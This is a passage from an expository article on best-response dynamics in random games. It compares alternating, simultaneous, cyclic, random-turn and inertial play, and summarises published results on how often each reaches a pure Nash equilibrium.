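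Heinrich and colleagues conclude that a fixed cyclic order and random turns reach an equilibrium with the same probability in random two-player games. In a single game, the first random draw can still affect the outcome, since it decides who starts. The argument for equal probabilities fails with three players, because the draw also decides which of the other two moves next. In large three-player games, a fixed cyclic order is far less likely to reach an equilibrium than random turns.

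### How often alternating play succeeds

Suppose each player has m actions, all payoffs are independent random draws, and player 1 moves first. The action a player chooses becomes the other player's environment. If the other player has never faced that environment before, their best response is equally likely to be any of their m actions. If they have faced it before, they respond as they did then, and play repeats in a loop from that point on.

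If no loop has closed before step i, the waiting player has already faced ⌊i/2⌋ different actions of the mover, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The mover's best response is one of these with probability ⌊i/2⌋/m, and the loop then closes. If the best response is the mover's current action, which is one of the ⌊i/2⌋, the mover stays put and play is at an equilibrium. If it is any of the others, play enters a best-response cycle. A loop that closes at step 2 or 3 is therefore always an equilibrium, while one that closes at step 14 is an equilibrium with probability 1/7.

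Heinrich and colleagues turn this into an exact formula, which also covers players with different numbers of actions, m₁ and m₂. Let s(i) be the player who moves at step i. A loop of 2k steps contains k actions of each player, so k = 1 is an equilibrium and any larger k is a best-response cycle. The probability that play enters a loop of 2k steps at step t is

P(k, t) = (1/m₍ₛ₍ₜ₊₂ₖ₋₁₎₎) · ∏ᵢ (1 − ⌊i/2⌋/m₍ₛ₍ᵢ₎₎), with i running from 1 to t + 2k − 2.

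The product is the probability that no loop closes during the first t + 2k − 2 steps. The factor in front is the probability that the next mover picks the one action that closes a loop of the right length. Here k can be at most m* = min(m₁, m₂), and t can be at most 2(m* − k + 1).

With two actions each, the formula gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for entering an equilibrium at steps 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 7/8. With the remaining probability of 1/8, play enters a four-step cycle at step 1. Counting directly gives the same result. Two of the 16 possible tables of best responses are matching pennies, where play always cycles. The other 14 have at least one equilibrium, and play reaches one from every start.

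With three actions each, the players are no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium when one exists. They might agree on action 3 but play matching pennies with actions 1 and 2, in which case they reach the equilibrium only if they start at the right action. The gap between how often an equilibrium exists and how often the players reach it widens quickly as the number of actions grows.

| Actions per player | Probability that an equilibrium exists | Probability that alternating play reaches one | √(π/m) |
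|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.253 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.770 | 1.023 |
| 10 | 0.672 | 0.482 | 0.560 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.169 | 0.177 |

The last column is the value that Heinrich and colleagues derive for large m. It is useless for very small games, where it exceeds 1, but is a close approximation by m = 100. Before a loop closes, each new step has a 1/m probability of reaching an equilibrium, and loops take about √(πm) steps to close on average. Multiplying the two gives the column's value, √(π/m).

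The time a loop takes to close has the same distribution as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday. For large m, the probability that no loop has closed by step x√(2m) is close to exp(−x²/2). With 100 actions per player, this probability is about 61 per cent at step 14 and 14 per cent at step 28. Heinrich and colleagues call this the time when play hits a cycle, but the quantity in their proof is the time when the loop closes. Play enters the loop earlier, at the first profile that it later revisits.

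Play ends in a cycle more often than at an equilibrium because few starting points lead to an equilibrium, even though equilibria are no rarer than cycles of any given length. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, count the loops in a random game. For k much smaller than √m, there are on average about 1/k loops of 2k steps: one equilibrium (k = 1), half a four-step cycle and a third of a six-step cycle. Yet Heinrich and colleagues find that play is about equally likely to end in a loop of any of these lengths, with probability √(π/m) each. On average, about k times as many starting points must therefore lead to a cycle of 2k steps as to an equilibrium. Cycles much longer than √m hardly ever occur.

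These counts depend on how the two players' payoffs are related. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Karelas and colleagues find the same average number of cycles of each length as with independent payoffs, but far fewer equilibria. With ten actions each, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,200 has an equilibrium. If both players have the same payoffs, there are no cycles and about m/2 equilibria.

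### Why better responses escape

In large random games, players who switch to any improving action are much more likely to reach an equilibrium than players who always switch to the best one. *When "Better" is better than "Best"* (Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza, 2020) studies a process in which a randomly drawn player switches to an action picked at random from those that would raise their payoff. As m grows, the probability that this process reaches an equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e, which is also the limit of the probability that one exists. Better responders therefore reach an equilibrium in almost every large game that has one. For best responders, the same paper shows that the probability of reaching an equilibrium is at most 1/m + √(π/m), which tends to zero.

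The difference lies in how easily a trap can form. A trap is a set of profiles that play cannot leave. In the game's table, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and a four-step cycle of best responses uses two rows and two columns. Each possible cycle requires four particular best responses, which occur together with probability 1/m⁴. There are almost m⁴/2 possible cycles, so a game has about half a cycle on average.

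The same four profiles can trap better responders only if neither player can improve by moving to a profile outside them. The four must therefore contain player 2's two highest payoffs in each of the two rows and player 1's two highest in each of the two columns. With 100 actions per player, a given pair of profiles in a row or column contains the relevant player's top two payoffs with probability 1/4,950. All four conditions hold together with probability 1/4,950⁴, and there are 4,950² ways to choose two rows and two columns. The average number of such traps per game is therefore at most 1/4,950², or about four per hundred million games.

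Larger traps are also unlikely in a game that has an equilibrium. No profile in the equilibrium's row or column can belong to a trap, because one player could improve by switching straight to the equilibrium. Suppose a trap has j profiles in one row. In each of those j columns, player 1 must prefer the trap's row to the equilibrium's row, since otherwise player 1 could leave the trap by switching to the equilibrium's row. Each of these preferences holds with probability ½, so all of them hold with probability (½)ʲ. A large trap with only a few profiles in each row and column would need a great many of the highest payoffs to fall in specific places. Amiet and colleagues prove that the total probability of all these cases vanishes as m grows. Their theorem does not cover how long better responders take to reach an equilibrium.

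### Simultaneous play is two alternating paths

When both players move at once, each responds to the other's previous action. Let x₀ and y₀ be the initial actions of players 1 and 2.

| Step | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₀ | y₀ |
| 1 | x₁, the best response to y₀ | y₁, the best response to x₀ |
| 2 | x₂, the best response to y₁ | y₂, the best response to x₁ |
| 3 | x₃, the best response to y₂ | y₃, the best response to x₂ |

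In the sequence x₀, y₁, x₂, y₃, …, each action after the first is the best response to the one before. Alternating play would follow this path if player 2 moved first. If player 1 moved first, it would follow the path formed by the remaining actions, y₀, x₁, y₂, x₃, …. Simultaneous play runs both paths at once without either affecting the other, and every profile combines one action from each.

The outcome of simultaneous play therefore depends only on where the two alternating paths end. If both end at the same equilibrium, simultaneous play reaches it too. If they end at two different equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), simultaneous play switches between (x, y′) and (x′, y) forever. Each of these profiles combines one action from each equilibrium, but neither is itself an equilibrium. If either path ends in a best-response cycle, simultaneous play cycles as well.

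A coordination game shows how this happens. Each player chooses action 1 or 2, and both get a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The best response is always to copy the other player, and both (1,1) and (2,2) are equilibria. Suppose play starts at (1,2). As in Boucher's two-player example, the result of alternating play depends on who moves first. It ends at (2,2) if player 1 does and at (1,1) if player 2 does. If both move at once, they swap to (2,1), then back to (1,2), and so on without end, because the path from player 1's initial action leads to (1,1) and the path from player 2's leads to (2,2).

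With two players, simultaneous play reaches an equilibrium only from profiles where alternation would reach the same equilibrium whichever player went first. In random games with two actions each, simultaneous play succeeds slightly less often than alternation, at a rate of 13/16 compared with 14/16. It fails from every start in the two matching-pennies tables and from half the starts in the two coordination tables, and it always succeeds in the other 12. In large potential games, simultaneous play almost always fails, although alternation always succeeds.

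### Two-step cycles in large potential games

With unique best responses, simultaneous play in any two-player potential game ends either at an equilibrium or in a two-step cycle. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove this as a lemma for random potential games. They track the potential along two paths, one through (x₁, y₀), (x₁, y₂), (x₃, y₂) and so on, and the other through (x₀, y₁), (x₂, y₁), (x₂, y₃) and so on. Alternating players would visit the profiles on each path in order, though simultaneous players may never visit them. The potential rises along each path until the path reaches an equilibrium, as alternating play in a potential game always does. Once both paths have stopped, each player's actions repeat every two steps.

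Their main theorem says that in large games the two-step cycle is the usual outcome. Take any ε between 0 and 1. If m is large enough, simultaneous play in a random two-player potential game enters a two-step cycle within

log(ε) / log(3/4)

steps, with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01 this is about 16 steps, and the number does not grow with m.

The proof draws each value of the potential only when a player needs it. Suppose player 1 has just chosen the best of m − 1 new values in a column. Player 2 then compares this value with m − 2 new ones in the row. Each of these 2m − 3 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the largest is the one player 1 chose with probability (m − 1)/(2m − 3), slightly more than ½. In that case, player 2 has no better action and the path has reached an equilibrium. Otherwise, player 2 switches to the largest of all 2m − 3 values, which is even harder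 to beat at the next step.

Once one path has ended, the other has at least a ½ chance of ending at each step. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues combine the two chances into a probability of at least ¼ that play enters its cycle, so the probability that it has not done so after T steps is at most (3/4)ᵀ. Setting this bound equal to ε gives the formula above.

Players may return to values they have already seen, which are no longer fresh draws. The proof therefore follows a simplified process in which players can choose only actions they have not yet played or the action they played two steps earlier. This process cannot settle at an equilibrium and must end in a two-step cycle. The proof then shows that real play rarely departs from this process. For each player, the probability of returning to some older action within T steps is at most (T − 1)(T − 2)/(2(m − 1)). With T = 16 this is 105/(m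 − 1), which is small for m = 100,000 but greater than 1 for m = 50. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for games with a few dozen actions, where the evidence comes from simulations.

The limit of 16 steps is very conservative. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, calculate exactly how long alternating play takes in random two-player potential games. For large m, their formula implies that the probability of not having reached an equilibrium after t steps is close to 1/(t + 1)!, and that the average time is e − 1, or about 1.72 steps. Since simultaneous play consists of two such paths, the probability that at least one is unfinished after t steps is at most about 2/(t + 1)!. For t = 5 this is 1/360, so five steps are enough for ε = 0.01.

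### How the first mover settles the outcome

The two paths rarely end at the same equilibrium because there are so many equilibria. Collevecchio and colleagues show that the equilibrium reached under alternating play depends only on the second mover's initial action, because the first mover replaces their own initial action before anyone responds to it. If player 1 moves first, all starting profiles in the same column lead to the same equilibrium, and if player 2 moves first, all starting profiles in the same row do.

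Collevecchio and colleagues rank the roughly m/2 equilibria of a large random potential game from the highest potential to the lowest and calculate how many of the m columns lead to each when player 1 moves first. For the equilibrium with rank εm, where ε now lies between 0 and ½, the average number tends to

exp(√(1 − 2ε)).

The best equilibria attract about 2.7 columns and the worst attract 1, so even the best equilibrium attracts only a tiny share of the columns when m is large. Player 2's initial action is therefore unlikely to lead to the same equilibrium as player 1's.

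Alternating play favours good equilibria only slightly. With 100 actions there are about 50 equilibria, and the one that play reaches has an average rank of about 22, compared with about 25 for one picked at random. Play ends in the better half of the equilibria about 59 per cent of the time.

When two players who move simultaneously are stuck in a two-step cycle, one missed move by either player takes them to an equilibrium. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are the equilibria and play switches between (x, y′) and (x′, y). If player 1 fails to move at (x, y′) while player 2 switches to y, play reaches (x, y) and stays there. If player 2 fails to move instead, play reaches (x′, y′). Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues likewise suggest that a small random disturbance would break the cycle and let play settle.

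### Payoffs that only partly agree

Few real games give both players exactly the same interests, so it matters whether these results hold when payoffs are only correlated. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues simulated 10,000 games with 50 actions per player, drawing the two players' payoffs at each profile from normal distributions with correlation λ. They used various values of λ, where 0 means independent payoffs and 1 means a potential game. Simultaneous play ended in a two-step cycle in at least 90 per cent of games only when λ was 0.9 or more. It also reached a cycle in far fewer steps at high correlations than at low ones.

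In simulations of 1,000 games with 500 actions, a correlation of 0.75 was enough to reach the same 90 per cent. Larger games therefore seem to need less agreement between the players to behave like potential games. The cycling, however, appears to be specific to two-player games, since similar simulations with three or four players mostly reached an equilibrium when correlation was high.

Mimun and colleagues prove a related result for alternating play, using a different kind of correlation. At each profile, the two players get the same payoff with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. If p is 0, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 0 as the number of actions m grows, even if the players have different numbers of actions. If p is any fixed number above 0, the probability tends to 1. This also holds if p shrinks slowly enough as m grows, for example like 1/log m.

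Part of the reason is that even occasional agreement creates many equilibria. A profile with equal payoffs is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2m − 1), as in a random potential game, instead of 1/m². With m actions each, the average number of equilibria is

p·m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p).

For m = 100 and p = 0.1 this is about 5.9, compared with 1 when p is 0.

The outcome then depends on whether play finds one of these equilibria before it closes a loop. When a player switches to a best response, the new profile has equal payoffs with probability p. The other player's payoff is then also high, so the profile is an equilibrium about half the time. Play therefore takes roughly 2/p steps to find an equilibrium, whereas it takes about √(πm) steps to close a loop when payoffs are independent. With p = 0.1 and m = 10,000 actions, finding an equilibrium takes around 20 steps and closing a loop takes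 177, so play usually reaches an equilibrium. With p = 0.01, finding an equilibrium takes around 200 steps, so play reaches one reliably only in much larger games.

In these games, alternating play reaches an equilibrium with probability tending to 1 whichever player moves first, so both of the paths that make up simultaneous play end at equilibria. For any fixed p above 0, simultaneous play in large games therefore almost always ends at an equilibrium or in a two-step cycle, even though the game need not have a potential.

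## A fixed cyclic order with three or more players

With three or more players, a fixed cyclic order almost never leads to an equilibrium in large random games, although most of these games have one. Heinrich and colleagues prove this for independent payoffs, whatever the players' action counts. If there are n players and q is the smallest number of environments that any of them can face, the probability that cyclic play reaches a pure Nash equilibrium is at least

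1 / (4√(nq))

and at most

6n√(log q) / √q,

where log is the natural logarithm. Both bounds tend to zero as q grows. But if two of three players have two actions each, q is at most 4 however many actions the third has, and cyclic play succeeds with a probability of at least 7 per cent.

The bounds are the same for every cyclic order, because renumbering the players of a random game produces another random game. The order can still matter in a single game, as it did with the rotations 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 in the worked game.

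### How many equilibria there are to find

Some failures are unavoidable, because only about 63 per cent of large games have a pure Nash equilibrium. Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini proved in 2000 that, as q grows, the number of these equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so a game has exactly k of them with probability approaching 1/(e·k!). About 37 per cent of large games have none, 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two and 8 per cent have more.

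The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events that have little influence on one another. A large game has many profiles, and each has a tiny probability of being an equilibrium. Two profiles that differ only in one player's action cannot both be equilibria, since that player has just one best response to the others. If two profiles differ in more than one player's action, whether one is an equilibrium does not affect whether the other is. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found the 63 per cent limit for two players in 1968, and Melvin Dresher extended it to more players with many actions in 1970. Rinott and Scarsini's result also covers games with many players and few actions.

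The share is higher in small games. With three players and two actions each, 3,134 of the 4,096 possible tables of best responses, or 76.5 per cent, have at least one equilibrium.

### How a path closes

As with two players, play starts to repeat when a player faces an environment they have faced before. They give the same reply, so the next player also faces one they have faced before, and so on. This table shows the repetition in the worked game, with the order 1-2-3 and a start at (1,1,1).

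| Step | Mover | Actions of the other two | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | (1,1) | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | (2,1) | 2 |
| 3 | Player 3 | (2,2) | 2 |
| 4 | Player 1 | (2,2) | 2 |
| 5 | Player 2 | (2,2) | 1 |
| 6 | Player 3 | (2,1) | 1 |
| 7 | Player 1 | (1,1) | 2, as at step 1 |

At step 7, player 1 faces the same environment as two rounds earlier, so play is in a two-round cycle. If player 1 instead faced the same environment as one round earlier, play would be at an equilibrium, because the other two players would each have kept their action for a whole round and player 1 would now do the same.

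Play therefore reaches an equilibrium only if, the first time any player faces an environment again, it is the one that player faced in the previous round. Early on, players have few other environments to return to. After 50 rounds, the player moving has faced about 50, and returning to any but the latest starts a cycle.

The birthday problem gives the time until the path closes. After r rounds, a player has faced r environments, which form r(r − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair matches with a probability of about 1/q, so a match becomes likely once r is around √q. Until then, each step has about a 1/q chance of bringing play to an equilibrium. For a fixed number of players, the number of steps before the path closes is proportional to √q, so the chance of reaching an equilibrium is proportional to √q × 1/q = 1/√q.

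A slightly more careful count shows how the number of players enters. Suppose all n players have the same large number of actions. Any of them can close the path, which takes about √(πnq/2) steps on average. Multiplying by 1/q gives a success probability of roughly

√(πn / (2q)).

For n = 2 this is √(π/q), the limit for alternating play in large two-player games. It is an estimate, not a proof, because it treats the environments as independent random draws.

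### Replacing play with a memoryless walk

In real play, the environments are not independent, because players who return to an old environment must repeat their old reply. Each step can therefore depend on the whole path so far. Heinrich and colleagues handle this dependence with a coupling, a standard technique in probability that builds two processes from the same random draws so that facts about the simpler one carry over to the other.

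The simpler process is a random walk in which players take turns in the same cyclic order, but each mover picks an action at random, regardless of the environment. Every other player picks a new action between consecutive turns of player 1. The environments that player 1 faces on successive turns are therefore independent, and each is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, as the birthday problem requires.

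The second process uses the walk's draws to fill in a table of best responses as play proceeds. The first time a player meets an environment, the walk's draw becomes the reply and goes into the table, and the player repeats that reply whenever the environment recurs. Every path has the same probability as it would if the whole game were drawn in advance, so the second process has the same distribution as best response dynamics in a random game.

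Both processes make the same moves until a player faces an environment they have faced before, so this first happens at the same step in both. After that, their moves can differ. At step 7 in the table above, real play must continue with action 2, while the walk picks action 1 half the time and leaves the loop. The walk therefore gives the right distribution for when the path closes, but it can't be used to predict where play ends up.

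To bound the chance of finding an equilibrium, Heinrich and colleagues fix a profile x and suppose that it is an equilibrium. Before play starts, they enter each player's action in x in the table as the reply to the others' actions in x. Play can reach x within t steps only if some mover faces the environment in which the others play their actions in x, which happens with probability at most t/q. Each profile has the same probability of being an equilibrium, and these probabilities add up to 1, so the chance of reaching an equilibrium within t steps is also at most t/q.

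The upper bound combines this with the birthday count. For any number of rounds r, the chance of ever reaching an equilibrium is at most the chance of doing so within r rounds, plus the chance that the path is still open after r rounds. This is at most

nr/q + exp(−(r − 1)²/(2q)).

With r close to √(2q log q), the first term is about n√(2 log q)/√q and the second is at most about 1/q. The constant 6 in the theorem leaves room for rounding. The factor √(log q) comes from waiting until the path has almost certainly closed, which is longer than a typical path takes to close.

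The lower bound comes from considering only the first √(q/n) or so rounds. With probability at least ½, no player meets the same environment twice in these rounds. In that case, the player with q possible environments meets about √(q/n) different ones. Each of the q environments is equally likely to be the one that belongs to x, so the chance of meeting it is about √(q/n)/q = 1/√(nq). Multiplying by ½ and allowing for rounding gives 1/(4√(nq)).

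### How close the bounds are

The bounds determine what happens in the limit but are far apart in games of ordinary size. The next table gives the bounds for three players with the same number of actions, so q is the square of that number. For comparison, it includes the exact probability for two players with q actions each.

| Actions per player | q | Lower bound | Two players with q actions each | Upper bound |
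|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.695 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.169 | 3.9 |
| 51 | 2,601 | 0.0028 | 0.034 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0018 | 0.067 |

A probability can never exceed 1, so the upper bound is uninformative for three players with fewer than 51 actions each. With two actions per player, it is uninformative for fewer than 19 players.

Heinrich and colleagues used simulations to study smaller games. For each combination of numbers of players and actions, they drew ten batches of 1,000 random games and ran cyclic play on each game from a random starting profile. With 10,000 games per combination, the standard error of the measured frequency of success is at most half a percentage point. In games with two, three and four players, success became rarer as either the number of players or the number of actions grew.

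They then compared games that had different numbers of players and actions but the same q. The frequencies were all fairly close to the exact values for two players with q actions each. Four players with ten actions each should therefore reach an equilibrium about as often as two players with 1,000 actions each, who do so about 5.5 per cent of the time. The theorem establishes the link between q and the success rate only for large games, but the link also holds approximately in small ones.

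The match is not exact. Following every possible path gives a success probability of 1,477/2,048, or 72.1 per cent, for three players with two actions each, against 69.5 per cent for two players with four actions each. In games with many actions, the estimate √(πn/(2q)) implies that three players succeed about 1.22 times as often as two players with the same q, and four players about 1.41 times as often. Increasing q has a much larger effect, reducing the success rate from about 70 per cent to less than 1 per cent over the range in the table.

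### Requiring success from every start

The theorem averages over starting profiles, so a game in which cyclic play reaches an equilibrium from a quarter of them counts as a quarter of a success. In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2020) use a stricter standard, calling a game convergent only if cyclic play reaches an equilibrium from every starting profile. The worked game does not meet this standard under the order 1-2-3, because play from (1,1,1) ends in a cycle.

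For three players with two actions each, the two standards give similar results.

| Condition | Number of tables, out of 4,096 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The game has an equilibrium | 3,134 | 76.5% |
| Cyclic play reaches one from a random start | 2,954 on average | 72.1% |
| Cyclic play reaches one from every start | 2,870 | 70.1% |

Of the 2,870 convergent tables that Wiese and Heinrich count, 1,984 have one equilibrium, 828 have two, 56 have three and 2 have four. Every table with three or four equilibria is convergent.

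In larger games, the standards diverge. Wiese and Heinrich give an exact formula for two players with m actions each. The share of games that are convergent and have exactly k equilibria is

(2m − k) / (m²(k − 1)!) × [m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1) / mᵏ]².

Summing this over k for m = 100 gives 5.2 per cent, whereas alternating play from a random start succeeds in 16.9 per cent of cases. For large m, the sum is close to 2e/m, which shrinks much faster than √(π/m). A game fails the stricter test if it contains even one cycle, no matter how few starting profiles lead to it.

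With more players, Wiese and Heinrich give an exact formula only for convergent games with a single equilibrium. In such a game, the replies to all environments form a tree whose branches lead to the equilibrium, and a theorem of Gustav Kirchhoff gives the number of such trees. When all players have the same large number of actions, the share of these games is about n/q. Wiese and Heinrich also prove that convergent games with more equilibria are always less common than those with fewer. Because the average number of equilibria is one, at most one game in K has K or more. The total share of convergent games therefore also tends to zero.

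For three or more players, this limit also follows from the theorem of Heinrich and colleagues, because a game in which every start succeeds counts fully toward the average success rate in that theorem. The limit does not imply the theorem, because if every game failed from just one starting profile, no game would be convergent, yet cyclic play from a random start would nearly always succeed.

### What "almost all games" means

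When payoffs are independent, every table of best responses is equally likely. The claim that cyclic play fails in almost all large games therefore means that it fails for almost all tables, which doesn't show how often each kind of game comes up in practice.

Cyclic play can fail to reach an equilibrium even when a route to one exists. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) calls a game connected if it has an equilibrium and best responses by single players can lead from every profile that is not an equilibrium to every equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of connected games among those with an equilibrium tends to about 98.7 per cent for three players and all but about 2 in 100,000 for four. Following these routes requires the right player to move at the right moment, but a rotation fixes the order of moves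 in advance. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) proves that if turns are random instead, play reaches an equilibrium with a probability close to 1 in two-action games with many players and rare payoff ties.

The main objection to this way of counting is that real games have structure. On a road network, a driver's delay depends on how many others use the same roads, and similar prices usually bring a firm similar profits. In a random game, a player's payoffs at neighbouring profiles are independent. Games with structure can be common in applications and still make up a negligible share of all payoff tables.

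Cyclic play always reaches an equilibrium in potential games, which have no best-response cycles. With three players and two actions each, 1,862 of the 4,096 tables (45 per cent) have no such cycles. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that, among n-player games with an equilibrium, the share without best-response cycles is at most exp(−cn2ⁿ), where c is a positive constant. A result about almost all large games can therefore leave out every potential game. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues say Heinrich and colleagues showed that cyclic orders "generally fail to reach equilibrium", which is true only if "generally" refers to games with independent payoffs.

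Johnston and colleagues compare the study of typical games with research on algorithms such as the simplex method, which is slow on specially constructed problems but fast on most others. Cyclic play, by contrast, does badly on typical games but well on a special class of games that economists and computer scientists often use.

Heinrich and colleagues defend random games as a null model, a baseline that assumes nothing about a particular setting. With this baseline, their theorem implies that the existence of an equilibrium is not enough reason to expect players in a large game to reach one by taking turns. Anyone who expects this has to identify something about the payoffs that leads players there.

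### Payoffs that are correlated between players

One simple kind of structure is agreement between players about which profiles are good. In the 2021 version of their paper, Heinrich and colleagues simulated games in which the players' payoffs at each profile came from normal distributions with the same correlation between every pair of players. The correlation ranged from −1/(n − 1), where the payoffs at each profile sum to zero, to 1, where all players have identical payoffs. For each combination of player count, action count and correlation, they drew 500 games and ran each for 5,000 steps.

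Cyclic play tended to reach an equilibrium more often when payoffs were positively correlated than when they were independent. Positive correlation creates more equilibria, so play is more likely to reach one before it starts to repeat. With three players and five actions each, a game has on average one equilibrium if payoffs are independent and 9.6 if they are identical. A game with identical payoffs is a potential game, so cyclic play always reaches an equilibrium.

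When payoffs were negatively correlated, cyclic play tended to reach an equilibrium less often than when they were independent. A profile that is good for one player is then usually bad for another, so few profiles satisfy everybody. Games that are close to zero-sum and have many actions hardly ever have an equilibrium for play to reach under any schedule.

Mimun and colleagues proved that even occasional agreement between two players is enough for alternating play to succeed in almost all large games. Their proof does not cover three or more players, where the evidence comes from the simulations.

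These simulations correlate payoffs between players, but each player's payoffs at different profiles are still independent, so similar actions need not have similar results. The simulations therefore cannot show how cyclic play performs in games where similar actions do have similar results.

### Comparison with learning rules

Heinrich and colleagues also asked in 2021 whether the failure of cyclic play matters for players who learn less mechanically. They compared best response dynamics with three well-known learning rules, which other researchers had fitted to people's behaviour in experiments.

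The first is a form of reinforcement learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller proposed in the 1950s. Each player chooses actions with certain probabilities and keeps an aspiration level, which is a weighted average of past payoffs. In the simulations, the latest payoff had a weight of 0.2. An action becomes more likely if its payoff is above the aspiration level and less likely if it is below. The size of the change depends on a satisfaction score between −1 and 1. With the simulations' learning rate of 0.5, a score of 0.4 raises an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Players need to know only their own actions and payoffs.

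In fictitious play, each player records how often every other player has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff against them. In best response dynamics, players respond only to the latest actions, whereas fictitious play gives equal weight to the whole history.

Replicator dynamics comes from evolutionary biology. Each player again has a probability for every action. An action's probability grows if its expected payoff is above the player's current average and shrinks if it is below.

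Under these rules, play can also settle at a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities and nobody can gain by changing theirs. For reinforcement learning and fictitious play, Heinrich and colleagues therefore checked whether the probabilities or beliefs had settled, rather than the actions themselves. They counted a run as settled if the probabilities of the main actions varied by less than 0.01 on average over its last fifth. Under replicator dynamics, probabilities approach their final values without reaching them, so they checked instead whether one action's probability kept rising while the others kept falling.

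With independent payoffs, all three learning rules reached pure equilibria less often as the number of actions grew, and cyclic best responses matched this decline most closely. With three players, best responses with random turns stayed near the 63 per cent ceiling, far above the learning rules, while simultaneous updating reached equilibria too rarely to match them. Cyclic play was also the closest match overall across 418 combinations of player count, action count and correlation, with two to seven players.

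The match is weaker if mixed equilibria count as successes, since best response dynamics cannot settle at one. Fictitious play with two players then converges much more often than cyclic play. In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play nearly always converges, as theory predicts, although such games rarely have a pure equilibrium. Part of the gap for replicator dynamics arises because the computer rounds very small probabilities to zero, so an action that would later have recovered can never return.

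Cyclic play is, surprisingly, the closest match, even though all players move at once under all three learning rules. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that memory partly explains this. Players who have built up probabilities or beliefs over many rounds change them only gradually, so they are less likely to overshoot than simultaneous best responders. In the games they plotted, the learning paths tended to follow the arrows of the best-response graph and often became stuck in its cycles, much as cyclic play does. Heinrich and colleagues did not measure how close the paths were. Their findings agree with earlier work on two-player games by Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer. Karelas and colleagues report that this earlier work found that a game's best-response cycles predict whether several learning rules converge.

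Heinrich and colleagues conclude that cyclic play could serve as a first approximation to how people play randomly generated games. This inference is indirect, because they compared cyclic play with learning rules and ran no experiments with people. The inference also depends on the choice of learning rules. In regret testing, players occasionally try other actions and change their behaviour if they find they could have done better. Regret testing reaches an equilibrium with high probability in essentially every game, so random turns approximate it better than a fixed cyclic order does.

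## Random turns and random subsets

A fixed cyclic order can stay in a best-response cycle forever because the player who could leave it never gets a turn at the right profile. If turns are random, that player is eventually drawn at the right moment. Suppose a game is weakly acyclic, and let L be the largest number of switches that the shortest path from any profile to an equilibrium requires. Wherever play stands, the next L draws have a chance of at least 1/nᴸ of following such a path. The probability that play misses in k blocks of L turns is therefore at most

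(1 − 1/nᴸ)ᵏ,

which tends to zero as k grows. Play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 from every start.

The bound is loose. In the worked game, L is 4 and n is 3, so the upper bound on the average is 4 × 81 = 324 turns. The true average from the farthest profile, (2,2,2), is 21 turns, because most wrong draws pick a satisfied player and change nothing.

When only one player moves at a time, weak acyclicity is also necessary for play to reach an equilibrium from every start. For example, consider a four-player game with two actions each that is not weakly acyclic. Players 3 and 4 want to copy each other. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies when players 3 and 4 both play 1, and otherwise want to copy each other. The equilibria are (1,1,2,2) and (2,2,2,2). But if players 3 and 4 both start at action 1, neither ever wants to switch, and players 1 and 2 cycle forever through four profiles,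 which form a trap.

In a game with three players and two actions each, a trap cannot coexist with an equilibrium. All three neighbours of an equilibrium on the cube lead into it, so a trap would have to lie within the other four profiles. These contain no cycle, because one of them is adjacent to the other three, and those three are not adjacent to each other. Every such game with an equilibrium is therefore weakly acyclic, and random turns reach an equilibrium in 76.5 per cent of all 4,096 tables, compared with 72.1 per cent for a fixed cyclic order.

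### Best response with inertia

Random turns require a mechanism to pick one player at each step, but best response with inertia does not. At each step, each player i independently updates with a fixed probability pᵢ between 0 and 1 and otherwise repeats their last action. A random subset of players updates simultaneously, each playing a best response to the previous action profile.

H. Peyton Young showed in 2004 that this process reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. The argument is almost the same as for random turns. The probability that player i is the only one to update is

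pᵢ × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ),

which is positive. If r is the smallest of these probabilities, the next L steps follow a shortest path to an equilibrium with a chance of at least rᴸ. Steps at which several players move may take play anywhere, but the same chance exists from wherever they lead. Potential games are weakly acyclic, so the result covers them too.

In the worked game, if all three players update with the same probability p, the expected number of steps from (1,1,1) to the equilibrium is

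1/p + (4 − 3p) / (p(1 − p)(2 − p)).

| Update probability p | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.63 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 14.2 |
| 0.99 | 104 |

Random turns take 9 steps on average. When p is small, no player updates in most steps. When p is close to 1, players nearly always update together and repeat the two-step cycle of simultaneous updating until one of them happens to miss a turn.

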